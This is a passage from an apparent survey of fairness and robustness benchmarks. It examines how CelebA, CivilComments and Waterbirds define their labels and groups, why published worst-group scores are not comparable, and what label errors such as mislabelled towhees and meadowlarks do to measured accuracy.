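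*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) still uses the CelebA faces but calls the attribute "sex" instead of "gender", to avoid claims about social identity. It also urges caution because a binary label cannot fully represent the visual traits involved. The change of word does not help much because, as Park and He point out, the label records how someone classified a person's appearance, which is neither biological sex nor self-identified gender. Park and He speak of "perceived" categories instead. Their reason for using CelebA is the most straightforward, because they set out to study the conventions built into its labels.

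That reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants to compare training methods. For them, CelebA's advantages are a correlation nobody planted, a large training set and years of published scores. The first two don't depend on gender, so researchers could in principle keep the photographs and choose another pair of attributes. They would lose the comparison with earlier work, and they might not get rid of gender either, since a pair involving lipstick, beards or neckties would bring much of it back. The task also has little practical value in itself. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses CelebA to test ways of steering image models, names it as an example of a dataset without high-stakes tasks. The main reason to keep this pair is therefore that new results can be compared with old ones, and that reason weakens as other benchmarks with unplanted correlations accumulate published scores.

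## How CivilComments defines toxicity, identity and groups

The labels in CivilComments take more steps to produce than those in Waterbirds and CelebA. Several people judge each comment, and researchers must then decide how to combine the judgments into one label, which identities to count, and how to sort the comments into groups. Researchers have defined these groups differently, so some published scores are not comparable.

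### Where the comments come from

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in for independent news sites. It closed in 2017 and left its public comments as an open archive for research. According to Hugging Face, the archive covers about 50 English-language sites from 2015 to 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, then hired people to label the comments for toxicity and for the identities they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presented the labeled comments as a test of whether toxicity classifiers treat comments about some groups worse than others.

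Borkan and colleagues count 1.8 million comments, while Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, gives a total of about two million. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 comments in the main file and 97,320 in each of two test files from a public competition, which accounts for the difference.

The archive has no user IDs, so the identity labels describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it. According to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue, raters also saw each reply without the comment it responded to. A reply such as "typical of them" can be friendly or hostile depending on the earlier comment, so raters had to guess which was meant.

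### From ratings to a label

Borkan and colleagues define toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Each comment had at least ten raters, and some had more than a hundred, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The toxicity score is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic.

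Koh and colleagues, who adapted the data for WILDS, turned this fraction into a yes-or-no label by majority vote, with a cut-off of 0.5. The label therefore doesn't distinguish between a comment that four of ten raters found toxic and one that none did, or between a comment with six votes and one with ten. They note that other cut-offs are possible. A lower one would move many borderline comments into the toxic class.

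Raters also scored comments on six narrower categories: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The benchmark's label does not use these scores, but WILDS includes them with the comments.

### Which comments have identity labels

Borkan and colleagues asked raters which identities a comment mentioned, using questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" The raters selected from 24 options covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. This method catches mentions that a keyword search would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Each identity also has a score, the fraction of raters who selected it. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) counts an identity as mentioned if its score is at least 0.5.

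Only about 450,000 comments went through this second round. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) puts the share at 22 percent of the full two million. They are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier rounds of labelling to preselect some comments that were likely to mention an identity. Otherwise, raters would have spent most of their time on comments that mention none of the identity options. Toxic comments make up 8.0 percent of the 1.8 million but 11.3 percent of the WILDS training set, probably because preselection raised the share of comments that mention an identity, and these are more often toxic.

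A comment without identity labels may still mention an identity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) samples from the full 1.8 million comments, and 18,217 of its 20,000 test comments (91 percent) count as mentioning no identity. In the WILDS test set, 61 percent of comments mention none of the benchmark's eight identities. The 2026 paper's share is probably higher because its sample includes many comments that nobody rated for identity, and these count as having none. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* supplements the human labels with models that detect identity mentions. Koh and colleagues instead left out the roughly 1.5 million comments without identity labels.

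### The WILDS version

Koh and colleagues reduced the 24 options to eight, so that every identity would have at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. Six are original options. "LGBTQ" merges five others (homosexual, bisexual, transgender, other gender and other sexual orientation), and "other religions" merges Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion. They dropped several options, including Asian, Latino, heterosexual and every kind of disability.

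Merging identities makes the estimates steadier but can hide a problem with one of them. When Borkan and colleagues tested Jigsaw's own classifier, its scores were skewed most toward toxicity for the identities that people attack most often online, including Black, homosexual and Jewish. In the WILDS version, high accuracy on comments about atheists could hide low accuracy on comments about Jewish people.

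The comments are split by article, so no article has comments in both the training and test sets, and a classifier cannot gain from having seen other parts of the same discussion. Of the 448,000 comments, 269,038 are in the training set, 45,180 in the validation set and 133,782 in the test set. Koh and colleagues tripled the number of articles in the original test set to measure accuracy on small groups more precisely.

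The table gives their count of test comments for each identity. The toxic share follows from the two counts.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic | Toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
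| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |

In the test set, 11.4 percent of comments are toxic. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments, almost three times as many as the smallest test group in CelebA.

The share of toxic comments varies widely with the identity mentioned. The odds that a comment is toxic are about 3.6 times those of the average comment if it mentions Black people, and slightly lower than average if it mentions Christians. But more than two thirds of the comments that mention Black people are non-toxic, so a mention, like gender in CelebA, can change a prediction only when the other evidence is inconclusive.

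### One comment under several schemes

Suppose someone writes, "The mosque and the Baptist church on our street share a car park, and nobody minds." One rater in ten finds this toxic, so its toxicity score is 0.1 and its label is non-toxic. Nine in ten raters select Muslim, eight select Christian, and two select "other religion". The comment therefore counts as mentioning two of the eight identities, Muslim and Christian.

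Koh and colleagues pair each of the eight identities with each label, toxic or non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. A non-toxic comment that mentions both Muslims and Christians belongs to the group of non-toxic comments that mention Muslims and to the group of non-toxic comments that mention Christians. If a classifier wrongly flags it as toxic, the classifier's accuracy falls on both groups.

Another scheme asks only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities at all. Idrissi and colleagues call this the coarse version of the dataset. It has four groups, and the comment enters just one of them, non-toxic comments with an identity. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the counts:

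| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| Non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |

In the training set, 16.4 percent of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9 percent of those that don't. The correlation coefficient between identity mention and toxicity label is only 0.13, less than half the corresponding figure for CelebA. The groups that go against the supposed correlation are toxic comments that mention no identity and non-toxic comments that mention one. The latter make up a third of the training set, so they are hardly a small group. The two smallest groups are the two toxic ones.

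The two schemes also cover different comments, because the 16 groups leave out every comment that mentions none of the eight identities. Koh and colleagues print one such comment, which rudely tells another commenter to learn to write a coherent sentence. Failing to flag it as toxic doesn't lower worst-group accuracy under the 16-group scheme, but the coarse scheme counts it like any other toxic comment.

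Researchers have used at least four further schemes. Koh and colleagues tried training with four groups based only on whether a comment mentions Black people, and also with a separate group for each of the 512 combinations of label and identities. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) adds every pair of identities to the original 16 groups, which makes 72. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* places each comment in a single group according to the first identity mentioned. The invented comment fits into them as follows:

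| Scheme | Number of groups | Groups the comment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight identities × label | 16, overlapping | Muslim, non-toxic; Christian, non-toxic |
| Any of the eight or none × label (coarse) | 4 | Identity, non-toxic |
| Black or not × label | 4 | Not Black, non-toxic |
| Single identities and pairs × label | 72, overlapping | The two from the first row; Muslim and Christian, non-toxic |
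| Exact combination of identities × label | 512 | Muslim and Christian only, non-toxic |
| First identity mentioned × label | One group per comment | Muslim, non-toxic |

All the schemes separate toxic from non-toxic comments. Koh and colleagues explain that, without this split, a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse in comments about the other. Splitting by label reveals both kinds of error, and worst-group accuracy is then the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity and label.

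"Any identity" has two meanings. The "identity_any" field in WILDS combines all the original identity options, whereas the coarse version uses only the eight identities. A comment that mentions only Asian people counts as mentioning an identity under the first definition but not the second.

### Why the scores are not comparable

Worst-group accuracy under the 16-group scheme is usually lower than under the coarse one. LaBonte and colleagues leave some published CivilComments results out of their comparison for this reason, including those of *Just Train Twice*. The following figures show the difference:

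| Source | Groups used for scoring | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 16 | 56.0% | 69.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 16 | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | 4 | 61.4% | 80.4% |

The rows do not match exactly. Koh and colleagues gave group DRO only two groups in training, toxic and non-toxic. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the two classes for the row listed as ordinary training, and they quote the group DRO figure from earlier work. Still, someone who compared 69.9 with 80.4 percent without checking how the groups were defined would conclude that group DRO had improved by ten points. The gap between the two schemes is much smaller for ordinary training, so no fixed correction converts scores from one to the other.

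The results that Koh and colleagues give for each identity allow an estimate of how much of the gap comes from scoring alone. Their group DRO models were right on 92.6 percent of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but on only 72.2 percent of those that mention Black people. On toxic comments, accuracy ranged from 69.2 percent for Christians to 79.6 percent for Black people. Weighted by group size, accuracy is about 86 percent on non-toxic comments that mention an identity and 75 percent on toxic ones. The lowest accuracy among the 16 groups is 69 percent, so pooling the identities would raise the same models' score by about six points, unless they did even worse on comments that mention no identity. The estimate is rough because it counts a comment with two identities twice. The rest of the ten-point gap presumably comes from differences in the networks and how researchers trained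 them.

A study can also use one scheme for training and another for scoring. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on four groups defined by toxicity and mentions of Black people, then scores on all 16. Idrissi and colleagues describe the coarse version as a way to train group DRO, but their worst-group accuracies for CivilComments, from 51.2 to 72.0 percent, look more like 16-group scores than coarse ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues adopt the coarse version from them in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) and state that they use it for both training and evaluation.

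"Four groups" is therefore also ambiguous. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) scores models on CivilComments+, its name for a variant with four groups based on mentions of Black people, and reports those results separately from the standard ones. The 16-group scheme is still in use, for example in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which also keeps the official WILDS splits.

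*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that every method scored lower on the 72 finer groups than on the original 16, including a version of group DRO that was given the eight identities. The score could not have risen, because it is the minimum across groups and the 72 include the original 16. But the drop does show that protecting each identity separately does not fully protect comments that mention two. Koh and colleagues caution that such combinations are too rare in the dataset for accurate estimates, so some of the drop may be noise.

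Training on finer groups does not necessarily help. Koh and colleagues found that group DRO performed about as well with all 512 combinations as with two groups. Methods trained on the four groups based on mentions of Black people scored between 65.6 and 70.0 percent. They did slightly better on comments about Black people, but worse on some others, such as non-toxic comments about LGBTQ people. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across several image and text tasks, where the choice of groups strongly affected how well methods for reducing bias worked, and some choices made results worse.

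### When the mention is part of the toxicity

Identity mentions become correlated with toxicity because people attack groups by name. If many training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity. This is an example of simplicity bias, as Borkan and colleagues also suggest, because recognising a name is easier than telling an attack from a neutral remark.

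Slides from a Jigsaw talk, published by Data Council, show that such a classifier gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" a score of 0.46. Jigsaw responded by adding 4,620 presumably harmless examples from Wikipedia articles to about 128,000 training examples, so that the group names would appear more often in innocent text. Borkan and colleagues later found that a classifier trained this way showed less bias on short comments, but the difference was much smaller across comments of all lengths.

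So far this resembles the case of the gull in the forest, but naming a group can make a comment toxic, whereas the background never changes whether a bird is a landbird or a waterbird. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, uses "Turkish people are useless" as an example in its instructions to annotators. With "these batteries" in place of "Turkish people", the sentence would be an ordinary complaint. According to those instructions, the same words can be toxic about one social group and not about another. *Explain the Flag* (2026) likewise counts hostility toward people because of their identity as hate speech, even when the comment contains no slur.

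The formula from Yang and colleagues makes the difference precise. If $x_{\text{core}}$ is the rest of the comment, here "are useless", and $a$ is the mention, then the attribute's factor

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}$$

is greater than one for $y = \text{toxic}$, whereas it is exactly one for a correctly labelled bird. Among sentences that call something useless, the toxic ones are more likely to name a group of people. The mention therefore adds real evidence, and even an ideal classifier would have to use it. One could instead count the mention as part of the core feature, but then the attribute and the core feature would no longer be separate, as they are in Waterbirds.

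*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also analyses CivilComments, warns that an identity label on a toxic comment does not mean that the toxicity is directed at that identity. "Only an idiot would tell my wife she can't park" mentions a woman but insults somebody else. The mention adds nothing to the toxicity, so a classifier that relied on it would label the comment correctly for the wrong reason. The toxic groups in CivilComments contain both comments like this and direct attacks on the identity, and the identity labels do not distinguish between them. The "identity attack" scores could help to distinguish them, and Koh and colleagues suggest using these scores to teach a classifier when an identity is the reason a comment is toxic.

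A text classifier should not ignore the attribute altogether. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes identities as central to hate speech, while noting that classifiers often learn to associate identity terms with abuse. A classifier that ignored every identity term would miss many attacks, and one that flagged every mention would wrongly flag non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Worst-group accuracy suits this task well because it penalises both errors without requiring that the mention have no influence on the prediction.

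Koh and colleagues read a high worst-group accuracy, relative to the average, as a sign that a model does not spuriously associate an identity with toxicity. A low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could instead arise if comments about some identities are harder to judge or their raters disagree more often. Training a model only on comments about one identity would help to show how accurate a model can be on them. Koh and colleagues could not run this comparison because some groups are too small. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4 percent of the training data.

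## Label errors in Waterbirds

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. A bird's species determines whether it is a waterbird, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic. The most serious error is that three species of land birds are labeled as waterbirds. Other photographs have the wrong species name from CUB, or a background that contains extra birds or shows both land and water.

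### Three land birds labelled as waterbirds

The three species are the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, which live in thickets, grassland and open woodland. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported that Waterbirds labels some land birds as waterbirds and attributed the errors to similarities between species names. A table of all 200 CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which species are mislabeled. It lists these three as water birds but the Green-tailed Towhee, a close relative of the Eastern Towhee, as a land bird.

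The likely cause is the word "tern", which is on the list of waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues used. "Eastern" and "Western" both end in "tern", so a program that searches each species name for the words on the list would take an Eastern Towhee for a tern. The Western Gull and Western Grebe would match too, but they are waterbirds anyway. "Northern" does not contain "tern", and the table correctly marks the Northern Flicker as a land bird. No other land species in CUB has "tern" in its name. This explanation is an inference from the names, but a strong one, because three errors placed at random among CUB's 157 land species would have only about a 1 in 630,000 chance of falling on exactly these three.

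The group sizes of the released dataset also point to three extra species on the waterbird list. CUB has 5,994 training photographs of its 200 species, or almost exactly 30 per species (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020, *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*). The training and validation sets of Waterbirds together make up these photographs. Only 43 CUB species belong on the waterbird list, so the two sets should contain about 1,290 waterbirds. They contain 1,379, about what 46 species would give.

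By the same averages, the three affected species have about 90 photographs in CUB's training set, four fifths of which stay in the Waterbirds training set, and about 87 in the test set. Waterbirds assigns backgrounds at random within each class, so these photographs should divide between water and land in the same proportions as the other waterbirds.

| Part of the dataset | Background | Photographs labelled waterbird | Of these, land birds (estimate) |
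|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Water | 1,057 | 68 |
| Training | Land | 56 | 4 |
| Validation | Water | 133 | 9 |
| Validation | Land | 133 | 9 |
| Test | Water | 642 | 44 |
| Test | Land | 642 | 44 |

Nearly 7 percent of the test images labeled as waterbirds therefore do not show waterbirds. These errors affect adjusted average accuracy much less than worst-group accuracy, because the adjusted average weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds make up less than a quarter of that set. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would lose about 1.6 points of adjusted average accuracy to these species, but about 7 points of worst-group accuracy.

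### Why a consistent error differs from random noise

The label errors in Waterbirds follow species. Every meadowlark is labeled a waterbird in both the training and test sets, so a network can learn to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds and have those answers counted as correct. By contrast, if someone flipped 7 percent of the test labels at random, no classifier could expect to score above 93 percent, because nothing in a photograph would indicate whether its label had been flipped.

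A model that has never trained on Waterbirds labels cannot learn this. Some models can sort photographs using only a description of the categories and what they already know about birds. Such a model would correctly call a meadowlark a landbird, and the benchmark would count the answer as a mistake. With 44 such photographs among the 642 waterbirds on land, the highest score it could reach by answering truthfully is

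$$1 - \frac{44}{642} \approx 93.1\%.$$

The exact ceiling depends on how many of the affected photographs got a land background. That number could easily be nine higher or lower by chance, which puts the ceiling between about 92 and 94.5 percent.

More generally, let $e$ be the share of a group with the wrong label, $c$ a model's accuracy on the rest of the group, and $q$ the probability that the model reproduces the wrong label. Its measured accuracy is

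$$\text{acc} = (1 - e)\,c + e\,q.$$

Suppose one model recognises 97 percent of the true waterbirds and reproduces the wrong label for only 3 percent of the mislabelled birds. A second model recognises 93 percent of the true waterbirds but has learned to call birds of the three mislabelled species waterbirds 80 percent of the time, so $q$ is 80 percent. With $e$ at 6.8 percent, the first model scores 90.6 percent and the second 92.1 percent, so the worse bird classifier ranks higher on the benchmark.

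High scores are therefore hard to interpret. *Just Train Twice* reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 percent for group DRO. If waterbirds on land were its worst group, that would be about 587 correct answers out of 642. A network with this score that had learned the wrong label for all 44 land birds would have recognised about 91 percent of the true waterbirds in the group, while one that had called all 44 landbirds would have recognised about 98 percent. At this level, a difference of a point or two between methods could come entirely from how well each has learned the wrong labels.

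Tuning can also favour models that learn the label errors. *Just Train Twice* chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, where about 9 of the 133 photographs labelled as waterbirds on land show land birds. Each photograph in that group counts for three quarters of a percentage point, so a version of a network that has memorised the three mislabelled species can score almost seven points higher than one that hasn't.

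It is unclear how readily networks learn the exception. The training set has only about 24 photographs of each species, and the Western Wood Pewee closely resembles flycatchers labeled as landbirds. About 23 of the 24 show the bird on water, so a network can reproduce the wrong label in training from the background alone. That shortcut fails in the test set, where half the photographs of each species show it on land.

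The error also makes the background statistically useful to a network. In a correctly labelled dataset, a network that recognised birds perfectly would gain nothing from the background. Suppose instead that a network can always tell land birds from waterbirds by their general appearance, but cannot tell one species from another. The training set has about 252 land birds on water, and 68 of them, or 27 percent, are labelled as waterbirds. On land, only about 0.1 percent of land birds are mislabelled this way. The background therefore helps the network predict which labels are wrong. "Landbird" is still the better answer for a land bird on water, but training rewards the network for being less sure of it when the background is water. This slightly strengthens the shortcut that the benchmark is meant to detect.

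### Birds already in the scenery

Some of the background photographs from Places already contain birds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that a composite labelled "landbird" can show both a land bird and a waterbird. They looked for such images by hand and removed them.

In these images the label correctly describes the pasted bird, but "what kind of bird is this?" has more than one answer. Suppose a warbler is pasted over a lake where several ducks are swimming. A network that predicts "waterbird" may have used the water as a shortcut or recognised the ducks. Worst-group accuracy counts both as the same error, although recognising ducks is the skill the task is supposed to teach.

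This problem probably affects landbirds on water more than waterbirds on land. Gulls and ducks are common and easy to see in pictures of oceans and lakes, while birds in pictures of forests are usually small or hidden by leaves. For waterbirds on water, an extra gull is consistent with the label. In the training set, gulls and ducks in the scenery would also make water backgrounds more predictive, for a reason that isn't spurious. The pasted bird is usually much larger than any bird in the scenery, so the effect on scores may be small.

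### Wrong species names in CUB

Waterbirds also inherits mistakes that CUB's annotators made. In *Building a Bird Recognition App and Large Scale Dataset with Citizen Scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) asked bird experts to check CUB and found that at least 4 percent of its species labels were wrong, which would be about 470 of the 11,788 photographs.

Anderson and colleagues used the experts' corrections to make a cleaned version of CUB. They corrected the label when the true species was another of CUB's 200, and removed 119 training and 133 test photographs of species that CUB doesn't include. If the error rate is 4 percent, the removed photographs account for slightly more than half of the errors. Cleaning the data raised accuracy at naming species by 2 to 3 points for every method they tried.

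The two-way label in Waterbirds should have far fewer errors than CUB's species labels. An annotator who confuses two species usually confuses two that look alike, such as a Common Tern and a Forster's Tern, or two sparrows, and both birds belong to the same class. The same applies to most of the 252 photographs that Anderson and colleagues removed. For example, a gull whose species is not in CUB can't be used to test whether a network can name its species, but it is still a waterbird.

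If annotators had confused species completely at random, about 35 percent of their errors would cross between waterbirds and landbirds, affecting 1.4 percent of all photographs. Of the 642 test photographs labelled as waterbirds on land, about 20 would then show landbirds, fewer than half as many as the three mislabelled species contribute. This is a rough upper limit, and the true number is probably close to zero because few landbirds look much like a gull or a grebe.

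These errors are also closer to random noise than the towhee error is, because they affect single photographs instead of whole species. Van Horn and colleagues found that this much noise does little harm in a large enough training set, but that accurate measurement needs a clean test set. In the Waterbirds test set, the labels that need correcting are mainly those of the towhees, meadowlarks and pewees.

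### Backgrounds with both land and water

A Places image labeled "natural lake" can show a wide wooded shore. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) includes examples of Waterbirds images whose backgrounds have features of both land and water. The bird's label is right in these images, but the background attribute is doubtful, so the image's group is uncertain. A sparrow in front of a mostly wooded lakeside counts as a landbird on water, but a network that associates trees with landbirds is unlikely to misclassify it. Such images make the minority groups easier to classify and worst-group accuracy somewhat higher than it would be with unambiguous backgrounds.

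Ghosal and Li object that group DRO has to put every image in exactly one group. In their variant, a separate network first estimates how likely each background is to be land or water, after learning from a small set of images with group labels. An image whose background is 60 percent likely to be water then counts 0.6 toward the water group and 0.4 toward the land group. The variant minimizes

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i \hat Q_{ig}\, \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\},$$

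where $\hat Q_{ig}$ is image $i$'s share in group $g$, $\ell_i$ is its loss, and $\tilde n_g$ is the sum of all the shares in the group. The last term, whose size the constant $C$ sets, makes small groups count for more.

On Waterbirds, the variant reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for ordinary group DRO. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison favors group DRO, which used group labels from both the training and validation sets, while the variant used only those from the validation set. Even so, the result does not suggest that mixed backgrounds hurt group DRO's performance much.

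### The corrected dataset

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues published a corrected version of Waterbirds in which they had relabelled the land birds and removed images with extra birds. They used it to test MaskTune, a training method that uses no group labels. MaskTune first trains a network in the ordinary way, then makes a heatmap of the pixels that most affected each answer. It blacks out those pixels and trains the network for one more pass through the altered images, so that the network has to rely on other evidence.

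On the corrected data, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8 percent, MaskTune 86.4 percent, and group DRO 89.3 percent. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60 percent for ERM on the original dataset, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the increase to fixing the two problems.

The corrections cannot take credit for the whole rise. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reran ERM only on the corrected data and took the earlier figure from the literature. That figure came from networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained for a very long time with little regularization, meaning little to stop them from fitting the training set perfectly. Their published command for group DRO on Waterbirds, for example, runs through the training set 300 times with a weak penalty on large weights. Other ERM results on the original labels are higher:

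| Source | Labels | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, as cited in *MaskTune* | Original | 60.0% | |
| Ghosal and Li | Original | 63.2% | 90.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Original | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected | 80.8% | 89.3% |

ERM's results thus vary by more than 12 points with the same labels. Measured from the best of these results, the rise from correcting the labels is 8 points instead of 21. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of the corrections, because *Just Train Twice* used group labels to tune ERM and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did not. But the two studies also differ in average accuracy, which was 97.3 percent in *Just Train Twice* and 94.0 percent on the corrected data. Better labels should not lower the average, so the studies must have trained their networks or computed their averages differently.

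Relabelling the test photographs would have had little effect by itself. In *Just Train Twice*, ERM correctly classified 72.6 percent of waterbirds on land and 73.3 percent of landbirds on water. If it had classified all 44 mislabelled land birds in the first group as landbirds, moving them to the right class would raise its accuracy on the remaining waterbirds to about 78 percent. Landbirds on water would then become the worst group, at about 72 to 74 percent, depending on how the network had classified the photographs added to that group. The rest of the rise must come from the removed images, from training on the corrected labels, or from differences in procedure.

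Correcting the labels may have weakened the spurious correlation in the training set. If Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues relabelled the photographs without changing their backgrounds, about 68 training images labelled as waterbirds on water became landbirds on water. The landbirds-on-water group would have grown by more than a third, from 184 to about 252, and the share of water backgrounds that show a bird labelled as a waterbird would have fallen from 85 to 80 percent. A higher ERM score after training on the corrected labels would then partly reflect an easier test.

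Correcting the labels did not raise group DRO's score, however, which was 89.3 percent on the corrected data and about 91 percent on the original. Group DRO networks may have already learned to call the three species waterbirds. But the score on the corrected data also varied by about 3 points between runs, which is enough to hide a real gain of a point or two. Running the same code several times on both versions would show whether there is one.

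### Which labels later studies use

The corrected version has not replaced the original. Sagawa and colleagues link to the original release on their code page and note that the WILDS software package downloads the dataset automatically. The corrected version is on the code page for MaskTune, so researchers who use the standard download get the original labels. A paper's group sizes usually show which version it uses. Ghosal and Li list 4,795 training images with 56 in the smallest group, which matches the original. Recent studies that mention neither the correction nor different counts most likely use the original as well.

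The errors also appear outside the composites. Wang and colleagues took unaltered CUB photographs and gave each species a land or water label, including the wrong ones for the towhee, the meadowlark and the pewee. They study knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model, here one that answers questions about images. They asked the model whether each bird was a land or a water bird, kept photographs for which its answer disagreed with the label, and edited the model to give the label instead.

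A model that correctly classifies a meadowlark as a land bird fails this check and is then edited to give the wrong answer. Because this selects for wrong labels, the three species could easily make up more of the test than their share of the water species, which is about 7 percent. Of the 500 edits in the test, 208 have "water" as the target answer, and 190 of those photographs show no water in the background, as one would expect of a meadowlark in a field. Wang and colleagues check each edit on another photograph of the same species. An edit that makes the model classify every meadowlark as a water bird passes that check too, because the whole species has the same wrong label.

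## Label errors and subjective attributes in CelebA

Waterbirds labels can be checked against a field guide, but CelebA has no comparable reference. Its label depends on how blond someone's hair looks in a photograph, and its attribute depends on whether an annotator took the person for a man. Some of its labels are plainly wrong, but many disputed ones concern hair that people could reasonably call either blond or brown.

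### What researchers know about the annotation

Researchers know little about how the labelling company worked. Liu and colleagues add only a footnote, where they assume that each picture has one "dominant" face and say that "users" labelled its attributes. They do not say how many people judged each photograph, what instructions the annotators had, or how often the annotators agreed. Wu, Bezold and colleagues point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) that the dataset came with no estimate of its labels' accuracy. It is also unclear whether the annotators saw full photographs or the versions cropped to the face, which can cut off part of the hair.

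### Audits of hair colour and gender

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA photographs for all forty attributes. The two disagreed about blond hair in 101 photographs and about gender in 23. If each annotator had marked about 15 percent of the photographs as blond, as CelebA's labels do, the second annotator would have disagreed with about a third of the first's blond labels.

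They also compared CelebA's labels across 5,068 pairs of duplicate face photographs, some of which differ in brightness or other edits. The hair label conflicts in 112 pairs. Unless the editing changed how the hair looked, one label in each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 1.1 percent of the hair labels on these photographs are wrong. The real rate is probably higher, because a mistake made on both copies causes no conflict. Conflicts also affect a larger share of the smaller class. Of the blond labels in these pairs, 7 percent belong to a photograph whose duplicate is labeled "not blond".

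The two annotators disagreed about hair 10.1 percent of the time, while CelebA's labels conflict across duplicates only 2.2 percent of the time. Perhaps one employee often labelled both copies of an image, or the company had an unpublished rule for borderline hair, either of which could make the labels consistent without making them accurate.

Checking accuracy requires deciding which labels are correct, and Wu and colleagues did this only for the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95 percent of the time. These include Male but not Blond_Hair. Lingenfelter (2021), in *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition*, relabelled samples for seven attributes that he considered objective, which also include Male but not Blond_Hair. *MAAD-Face* (2020) covers both Male and Blond_Hair. For each attribute, three evaluators judged 50 photographs that CelebA labels as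 having it and 50 that CelebA labels as lacking it.

| Check | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between two annotators (Wu and colleagues) | 101 of 1,000 | 23 of 1,000 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting labels (Wu and colleagues) | 112 of 5,068 | 12 of 5,068 |
| Wrong "yes" labels (Wu and colleagues) | Not checked | 21 of 500 |
| Wrong "no" labels (Wu and colleagues) | Not checked | 1 of 563 |
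| Wrong "yes" labels (Lingenfelter) | Not checked | 5 of 400 |
| Wrong "no" labels (Lingenfelter) | Not checked | 2 of 400 |
| Wrong "yes" labels (*MAAD-Face*) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong "no" labels (*MAAD-Face*) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The only direct estimate of the accuracy of the hair colour labels is 94 percent, from 100 photographs. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1 and 17 percent, and *MAAD-Face* treats its figures as indicators only. The uncertainty matters because the not-blond class is so large. If 6 percent of its labels were wrong, the training set would contain about 8,300 blond people labelled "not blond", a third as many as it has in the blond class.

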